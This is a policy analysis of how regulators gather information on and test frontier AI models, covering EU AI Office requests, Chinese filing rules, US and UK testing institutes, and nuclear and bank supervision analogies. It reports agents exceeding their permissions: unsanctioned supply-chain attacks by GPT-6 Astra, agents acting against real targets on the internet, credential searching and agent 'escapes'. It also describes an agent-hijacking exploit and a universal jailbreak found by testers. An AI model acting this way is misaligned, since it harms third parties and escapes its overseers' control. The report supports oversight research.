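The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, but published accounts give different dates. Mätzler gives Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is well placed to know because his firm represents model providers in the EU. That date is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, which relayed an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its powers that week. The note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be the date of the first requests because Euractiv had reported them three days earlier.

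There were two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security:

- how they protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some such developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

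The companies were legally bound to reply, although the documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Article 91 obliges a model provider to supply the information requested, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. EU law distinguishes a simple request from a request by formal decision only for AI systems, not for models. A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but if it chooses to answer, it can be fined for misleading the AI Office. Perhaps an official borrowed the label from that procedure. In practice, a company could probably have ignored the first request without being fined, because the Commission would send a second one before fining anybody, according to Euractiv.

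Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. A Commission spokesman told AFP that the law had already forced companies to give up information, but he declined to give details, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of the replies.

In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients for the first time, in an interview with the German news agency dpa and other agencies that appeared as *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had judged both companies' voluntary accounts of their hacks insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November it had asked them for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the new questions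 covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor.

The question about the number of incidents is the most valuable one. The RubyGems and German wiki cases left public traces, but a legal duty to give a full count, with a fine for a false count, is almost the only way to learn of incidents that did not.

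The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, though some newspapers called this an investigation. It planned to open them against both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also described a possible answer to the objection that the Act exempts research and testing. Under this theory, the offense would be failing to assess risk properly during internal research. The Commission's spokesman went further, telling AFP that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do not cover testing. If a court agreed with them, the Commission's powers would be weak for models it can't already buy access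 to, and fairly strong for the rest.

### Whether the AI Office has evaluated a model

The AI Office does not appear to have begun an Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, civil society organizations, members of the European Parliament and researchers published an open letter urging the EU to move on to evaluations, which suggests that none was publicly known to be under way. The Office did not have to open formal proceedings first, because Article 5 of the July rules lets it use its powers beforehand.

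The Commission has tested at least one closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. AFP reported in October that getting access had taken months, after American export control orders. AFP doesn't give a legal basis for the access, but the Commission most likely got it by agreement, because its talks with Anthropic began well before August, while it still had no power to compel anything. An EU official conceded that the same difficulty could arise again. Article 92 doesn't resolve the conflict a company would face if the US government forbade it to hand over a model and the Commission fined it for refusing.

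The AI Office may not yet have enough staff to make much use of full access. It had around 125 staff in October, after the Commission announced 38 more for enforcement at the end of July, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Only some of them supervise frontier models. In May Christoph described the responsible unit as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report in which Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the open letter, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Benifei told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough.

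The AI Office can also call on the scientific panel and on its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported his appointment in August. In September, the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment, a German trade publication relaying Heise's reporting. The Commission would not say which models it planned to test there. Until the environments are ready, examiners would have to work on the developer's servers, where the rules on logging matter most.

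### What happened when the Commission asked X for its algorithm

The Commission has had similar powers over the largest online platforms since 2023, under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The closest parallel to an AI case is its attempt to examine how X, formerly Twitter, ranks the posts it shows to each user. Like a closed model, the ranking system runs on the company's servers and changes often, and outsiders see only its output.

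The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it gave the company about four weeks to hand over internal documents on the ranking system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents about any changes it made during the rest of the year, and asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs so that officials could study directly how posts spread.

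In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, for misleading blue check marks, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to outside researchers. Outsiders could see most of these problems without internal documents. The Commission had still not reached a decision on X's ranking system. In January 2026 it widened that part of the case to cover X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok, the AI model of its sister company xAI. At the same time it opened an investigation into sexually explicit images made with Grok, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* describes as an early use of other EU laws against the risks of generative AI.

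After two years, the Commission had penalised conduct visible from outside the company but was still investigating the system inside it, which the company replaced in the meantime. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in two years. The order to preserve documents was a good way to deal with such replacements, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no explicit equivalent. The DSA team also had advantages that the AI Office lacks, including more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

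Christoph is more hopeful. He argues that the early DSA cases made platforms take the law seriously well before any had paid a fine, because they saw the Commission ask detailed questions and publish preliminary findings. He may be right, but he does not measure how the platforms' behavior changed.

### Filing and testing before release in China

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. During an inspection, the company must explain the source, size and type of its training data and how it labeled that data, and give officials technical help.

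In China, the company does much of the testing itself. Under a technical standard from February 2024, it must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, put a sample of at least 1,000 to its model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of the sample. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Officials then run their own tests. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were putting large batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive, to models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

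Chinese officials have more leverage than their European counterparts because their review comes before a model's release. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission of a powerful model but doesn't need permission to release it, so delay benefits the developer. In China, an unanswered question delays the launch, which is the kind of penalty for silence that unraveling depends on.

The Chinese system seems less useful for finding out about dangerous abilities. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, a threshold that is tolerable for rude or politically awkward output but makes the test useless for bioweapons. Much of the standard concerns political content. The filing duty also doesn't apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, which exempts models used only in-house.

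### Investigative powers in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the AI Act, so federal officials have to use general powers. The most relevant belong to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it suspects no offense. In an investigation it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

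The FTC has used two legal powers to demand information from AI companies. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about data security and ChatGPT's false statements about people. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their partnerships, and a year later its staff published a report on the terms. The orders produced information that the companies had kept private, but it concerned contracts and money, which FTC lawyers know how to interpret.

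On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). According to Axios, the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The FTC's powers are well suited to checking whether a company's public safety claims match its internal records, because a false claim can count as a deceptive practice. Its ability to take sworn testimony is an advantage over the AI Office, which has no clear right to such testimony in a case about a model. But the FTC has no express power to run its own tests on a company's servers. The agency would also have more difficulty pursuing a developer that described a dangerous model honestly than one that lied, even if the lie was about a safe model.

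The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to secure supplies for national defense, formally gives the federal government a stronger power. It lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Because a president can revoke a requirement that rests on an executive order, a developer that expects a change of government can delay its answers with little risk.

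## Voluntary access for government testing institutes

The US testing institute, CAISI, and its British counterpart, AISI, get closed models because developers agree to supply them. No American statute lets officials test a model on a developer's servers, but CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were not on sale.

### What the agreements cover

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five as all the major frontier labs, though Meta isn't among them. Britain's AISI, founded in November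 2023, has its own voluntary agreements with the main developers. Microsoft announced one alongside its American agreement, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

The American agreements allow tests before and after release. When CAISI announced the new agreements, it said that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that developers decide case by case. It also said that staff from other agencies may take part and that testing can happen on classified systems. AISI has had access to similar models and to unreleased prototypes of developers' filters. This access roughly matches the lowest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, with a few elements of the second.

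CAISI's announcement gave no minimum testing period. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. That is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice, but the order's 30 days are a maximum.

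AISI publishes some of its results. In the United States, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review under the June order, or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So the public may never learn that a developer declined. The developer faces no penalty for declining, because the order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

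### CAISI's changing role

The June order gave the most sensitive work to other agencies. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The order gives CAISI's parent bodies, the Commerce Department and its standards institute, only a consulting role.

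The White House finished the testing framework by early August and has kept it secret. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, says that the framework covers closed models, exempts open ones, and limits use of a model by the developer's employees during the 30-day review. If that last detail is right, the framework affects internal deployment more directly than the state disclosure laws do, though only for companies that volunteer.

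CAISI has been unstable. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

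In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence, and both could happen. The center still had no permanent head.

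Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. OpenAI's search of its own records for misbehaving agents would cost that much in 20 days.

### Tests that led to fixes in 2025

The best evidence that these agreements make products safer comes from work the institutes did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) gives OpenAI's account. In July CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software on the user's behalf, and kept testing it after release. CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, these flaws would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within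 one business day.

AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models and prototypes of the safeguards, let them read its monitoring system's reasoning, and switched off particular safeguards for them. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed some of its filters and products in response. Anthropic gives a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). After the testers found one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

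A skilled outsider, whether a customer or an attacker, might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent because they were in the released product. The work on the filters was different because customers can't turn off the safeguards one at a time. Testers with that access may find a weak safeguard that a stronger one was hiding, and they can do so in a prototype before anyone relies on it.

Both accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publicize weaknesses they haven't fixed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but this claim has a similar limitation because it comes from the annual report of the government department responsible for AISI.

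### The private briefings on Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, American officials learned about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mainly because the company chose to tell them. In Anthropic's own tests, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Before announcing the model, Anthropic consulted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and privately briefed senior officials, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*.

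On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the chief executives of five of the country's largest banks to warn them. The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement.

This was quicker than any of the disclosure laws would have been. California's law would at most have put the model in a quarterly summary. A company that wanted to avoid attention could have told the federal government nothing.

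But officials heard Anthropic's account of its own tests, at a time it chose, and they passed a warning based on that account to banks that couldn't check it. Notice & Comment points out that the factual basis for the warning is still undocumented. If the company had exaggerated what the model could do, or left out an embarrassing weakness in its own security, the officials would have had little to check its account against.

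The article proposes that regulators give everyone who attends such a meeting a written summary, which could stay confidential. A misleading briefing could then be caught later, because there would be a record of what the regulators told the banks. Checking whether the claims were true would still require someone else to test the model.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time in the hardest group of AISI's 95 short tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ordinary customers couldn't have run these tests on Mythos Preview because Anthropic didn't offer it to them.

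The results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. They also gave officials a comparison with competitors' models on the same tasks, which Anthropic could not provide. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks when AISI tested it, so restricting one company's model would not have kept this level of ability out of other developers' products for long.

GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. AISI says its simulated networks lack some security features, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

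### GPT-6 Astra with the cyber filters off

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before release, with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. It was testing whether an agent with permission to attack some targets leaves the others alone, rather than how skilled the agent is. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

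In the model's system card, OpenAI came to the more reassuring conclusion that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The company simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own work, and its monitors flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

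These findings can both be true, since Astra could behave better than Sol in ordinary programming and worse in a hacking exercise without filters. OpenAI's own numbers included a possible warning sign, because Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. But someone who read only the company's headline result would have expected Astra to behave better than Sol in AISI's test, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose their own tests.

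A customer couldn't have repeated the experiment, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. AISI's result matters most where a model runs without such safeguards, as in the Medicare case.

The test didn't visibly delay the model's release. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its finding on 28 September. OpenAI may have known the result earlier and changed something because of it. If it had ignored the result, AISI could have done little except tell ministers and publish.

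Testing models without their safeguards is also dangerous. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

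According to OpenAI, AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but had also given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. That access made the test more realistic, but it also made the mistake possible. AISI has since changed its security arrangements and says that more work remains. Developers now have a legitimate reason to hesitate before sharing an unprotected model, though the same agents could have done this in a developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

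### Why developers and institutes cooperate

Voluntary access benefits both sides. The developer gets free testing from skilled attackers, sometimes including people with classified knowledge of weapons or hacking, and can tell customers that a government has tested its product. The institute gets access without months of legal argument over the meaning of statutory terms such as "insufficient" information or "appropriate" means.

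The biggest advantage of voluntary access is probably candor. In 2025 the testers and engineers worked together for months, and the testers could ask for another prototype or a different setting. An engineer who expects a fine for any problem the testers find has a reason to answer only the question asked. The two institutes could not fine anyone, so telling them about a weak filter was relatively safe.

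Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has also hired strong technical staff at lower salaries than the private sector pays. Access to unreleased models presumably helps attract them.

AISI got Mythos Preview well before the European Commission did. Voluntary access can't fully explain that lead, because the Commission was asking on the same basis. AISI already had a relationship with Anthropic and a record of finding things the company wanted to know. A new institute that also lacked legal power might do no better than the Commission did.

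### When access depends on goodwill

AISI could not rely on its agreements in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models first. A letter that AISI published that month said Anthropic had stated that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The request is consistent with the June order, which gives the US government access before "other trusted partners", though the order doesn't mention foreign governments.

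On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, he said that keeping access had taken weeks of work with the US government and the developers, including talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at a Scottish country house.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats this as the end of an American block on all foreign testers, but ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the announcement doesn't show that AISI ever got access to Mythos 5.1. When asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

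A developer can grant access and still limit what testers learn. It can supply the model only a week before launch, leave the safeguards on, or submit its main product but withhold a stronger model that it uses internally. CAISI's total of 40 evaluations doesn't show how often any of this happened, because nobody has published a list of the models that developers did not submit. Testers who depend on developers to invite them back also have a reason to word their findings gently. No public evidence shows that AISI has done so, and its Astra result was unflattering to OpenAI, but secrecy on the American side makes it impossible to check whether CAISI has.

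### Proposals to make access compulsory

British ministers have talked about a law for years. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a coming AI bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. In mid-November AISI still had no power to compel access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

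Narayan's October plans concern incidents more than testing. The government is considering amending a cybersecurity bill, already in the House of Lords, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as a hospital, and not to the AI company.

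In May 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered requiring a review of models before release, largely because of Mythos. A draft order that month allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off the signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, and the order he signed in June provides for 30 days of voluntary access.

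In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, the White House described the reporting of AI security incidents as mandatory. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the White House named no penalties. A duty to report incidents also doesn't give testing institutes access to models.

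Members of Congress have drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May. Such a law would protect the center from abolition by a future president, but wouldn't necessarily let it demand access to a model. Congress would have to add that power explicitly. To fix the other weaknesses, it would also have to add a minimum testing period and a right to publish.

Britain has a harder problem, because the developers whose cooperation it most needs are American. A British law could stop OpenAI or Anthropic from declining a test for its own convenience. But if the US government told the company not to share its model abroad, AISI might not get access even with a legal right to it.

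## Government inspectors working inside companies

AISI and CAISI test a model for a limited time and then depend on the developer to offer them the next one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants all year, and the government assigns a team of examiners to each of the largest American banks. Lawyers call this kind of oversight "supervision." Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff without opening an investigation. Depending on what they learn, they might offer informal advice or delay a product.

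Discretion also allows supervisors to ease off. In May 2026 American bank regulators postponed some cybersecurity examinations to give banks more time to understand what Claude Mythos Preview could do, according to Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026). The postponement required no rule change. Examiners kept talking to the banks about the problem, and one regulator began trying out the model itself.

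Supervisors can object to a practice even when no rule forbids it. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains why banks need this kind of oversight. Regulators want to limit the risk that a bank will fail, but they can't measure that risk directly, so they regulate things they can measure, such as capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. International rules once required no capital against a promise to lend for up to a year, so banks arranged many of these promises to last just under a year. The banks were complying with the rule but taking more risk than the rule's writers had assumed. The public couldn't see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported it.

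AI regulators have the same difficulty. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so laws refer instead to computing power, written frameworks and test results. A developer can comply with these laws and still have a dangerous model.

An annual audit, like the one Illinois will require from 2028, also brings an outsider into the company, but the auditor leaves after checking compliance with set requirements. A supervisor is there often enough to notice when something changes. Under delegation, the company's own employees do some of the checking for the regulator.

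### A resident inspector at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident the next year. It has usually kept at least two at each site. Its authority comes from the Atomic Energy Act and from a condition in every plant's license. The owner must provide a rent-free office and give inspectors "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Inspectors can enter the control room at any hour after passing the same security and radiation checks as employees, and the owner may not warn staff that they are coming.

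Much of the inspector's routine work has no specific target. On an ordinary day the inspector reads the overnight logs, visits the control room and attends the managers' morning meeting. Later they might watch a pump test and compare it with the written procedure, or walk through a part of the plant where workers are making repairs. Inspectors also read the plant's database of problems reported by staff.

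Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant raise concerns with the managers who run it and, if that doesn't settle the matter, with the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC grades findings by color, from green for very low safety significance to red for high, and worse grades bring more inspections. The agency can also fine the owner or order a shutdown. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate, and they normally have to leave a site after seven years.

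### An examination team at a large bank

Federal law lets bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The law also requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 for many smaller banks. The biggest banks get much more scrutiny. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banks.

These teams spend much of their time reading the bank's internal risk reports, some of which arrive daily. They meet the heads of business units, the internal auditors and the board, and ask managers how they became comfortable with a particular decision. Sometimes they examine one subject in depth, such as credit-card lending, or compare how several banks handle it. Working on site matters less than at a nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks,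 has long kept examiners in the largest banks' offices, but British supervisors work mostly from their own offices.

If a conversation doesn't solve a problem, examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix it. They also rate banks from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and requires it to get approval to change its directors or senior managers. The agencies can also issue formal orders, impose fines, remove executives and hold up mergers. Tarullo notes that banks may fix problems more diligently when they need approval for a merger.

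### What the banking studies found

It is hard to measure whether supervision works, because regulators give the closest scrutiny to banks that already look risky. Simply comparing these banks with others would make supervision seem to cause trouble. Three studies use methods that address this problem.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve examiners (*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, 2020). The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and the largest banks in each district get more of the examiners' time than their size, complexity and risk would predict. A mid-sized bank may therefore receive close attention in a district with few large banks and much less in New York. The researchers matched banks that were among the largest in their district with similar banks that ranked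 lower in theirs. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

All the banks in that study had supervisors, so it measures only the effect of additional supervision. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden reduction in supervision. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan institutions in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move, and the number of examinations fell by about a third in the following year. The affected institutions took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere, and they later failed more often and at greater cost. The region also had a severe oil and property slump, but it started after the risk-taking had begun.

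In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal examiners applying identical rules to the same banks. The two take turns examining many American banks, on a schedule the banks don't choose. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and more banks failed in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones. The effect of supervision therefore depends heavily on who does it, which would be a concern if California, New York and Illinois each sent their own inspectors to the same AI developer.

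Tarullo reads the wider literature as evidence that supervision has made banks safer. He also points out that most of the researchers are affiliated with a federal banking agency, since outsiders can't see confidential ratings. Their affiliation gives them better data, but also some stake in the findings. These studies also mostly measure typical improvements across many banks, while the main worry about AI is a rare disaster at one company.

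### Failures with inspectors in place

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the pressurized water. The corrosion had gone on for years while Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors worked at the plant.

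The inspectors had known about several symptoms, according to a 2004 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. For example, filters in the radiation monitors kept clogging with boric acid and rust, but the inspectors didn't recognize this as a sign of serious corrosion. The plant's operator had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections of the lid. It admitted this in 2006 and agreed to pay $28 million.

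NRC headquarters then missed a chance to find the hole sooner. In autumn 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the lids of several similar reactors and drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse by the end of the year. The company wanted to keep the reactor running until its next refueling, and the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the decision, a finding the agency's chairman disputed. A more alert inspector might have caught the corrosion but could not have made headquarters act on its own staff's suspicions.

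The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had teams assigned to many of the banks at the center of the 2008 financial crisis. Afterward it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong. His 2009 report, based partly on interviews with staff, described examiners who were afraid to speak up and softened their criticisms until everyone could agree on them. They also deferred to the banks, partly because they relied on bankers for information, and one employee told Beim that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks.

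Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its staff gradually come to favor the interests of the companies they supervise. It can happen without bribery, because an examiner may hope for a job at the bank or may spend so much time with bankers that he or she starts to see risks as they do. Agarwal and colleagues found no support in their data for the idea that the prospect of bank jobs made state examiners lenient. They attributed the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and partly to a lack of resources.

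The standard protections against regulatory capture are rotating inspectors between companies and banning them from working for a company soon after supervising it. Senior bank examiners, for example, must wait a year. Comparing several companies on the same question also helps, because examiners can see when a practice that one bank defends is not normal elsewhere. But rotation removes inspectors just when they have learned how a company works. When Silicon Valley Bank grew large enough to move to a different supervisory team at the Federal Reserve, the handover delayed action on its problems, according to the Fed's review.

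That bank failed in March 2023 with capital well above the legal minimum. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, lists the warning signs:

- it had quadrupled in size within a few years
- 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble
- it held long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose
- for most of its last year it had no chief risk officer
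- when its internal models gave bad results, it changed the models' assumptions.

Supervisors had looked mainly at the bank's procedures for managing its cash and much less at whether it had enough cash. When they found a problem, they were slow to act. The Fed's review counted 31 open supervisory findings against the bank, about three times as many as at its peers. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it that day.

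Tarullo thinks failures like this will recur even when an agency's leaders want strict supervision. In good times, few people lobby for less lending. When regulators proposed guidance on risky commercial property loans in 2006, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many with large losses on these loans. Staffing has also fallen behind the growth of the banks. The assets of the five largest bank holding companies rose from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, while the number of OCC examiners rose by about 27%. And because senior officials can't easily tell whether an examiner is using good judgment, they impose detailed procedures, which discourage examiners from using judgment.

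He concedes that the public learns about supervision mostly when it fails. Nobody knows how many banks survived because an examiner intervened early. But three of the country's 25 largest banks failed within about two months in 2023, and he takes this as evidence that supervision was not strong enough to deal with serious weaknesses at banks that were obeying the rules.

### When the company employs the inspector

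The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. It used to appoint many of these people itself, and they reported to FAA staff. Since 2009, Boeing has selected its own, and they report to Boeing managers. When the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

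Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A congressional committee's 2020 report described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated. The company considered a delay that long potentially catastrophic. Several of the employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the result, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

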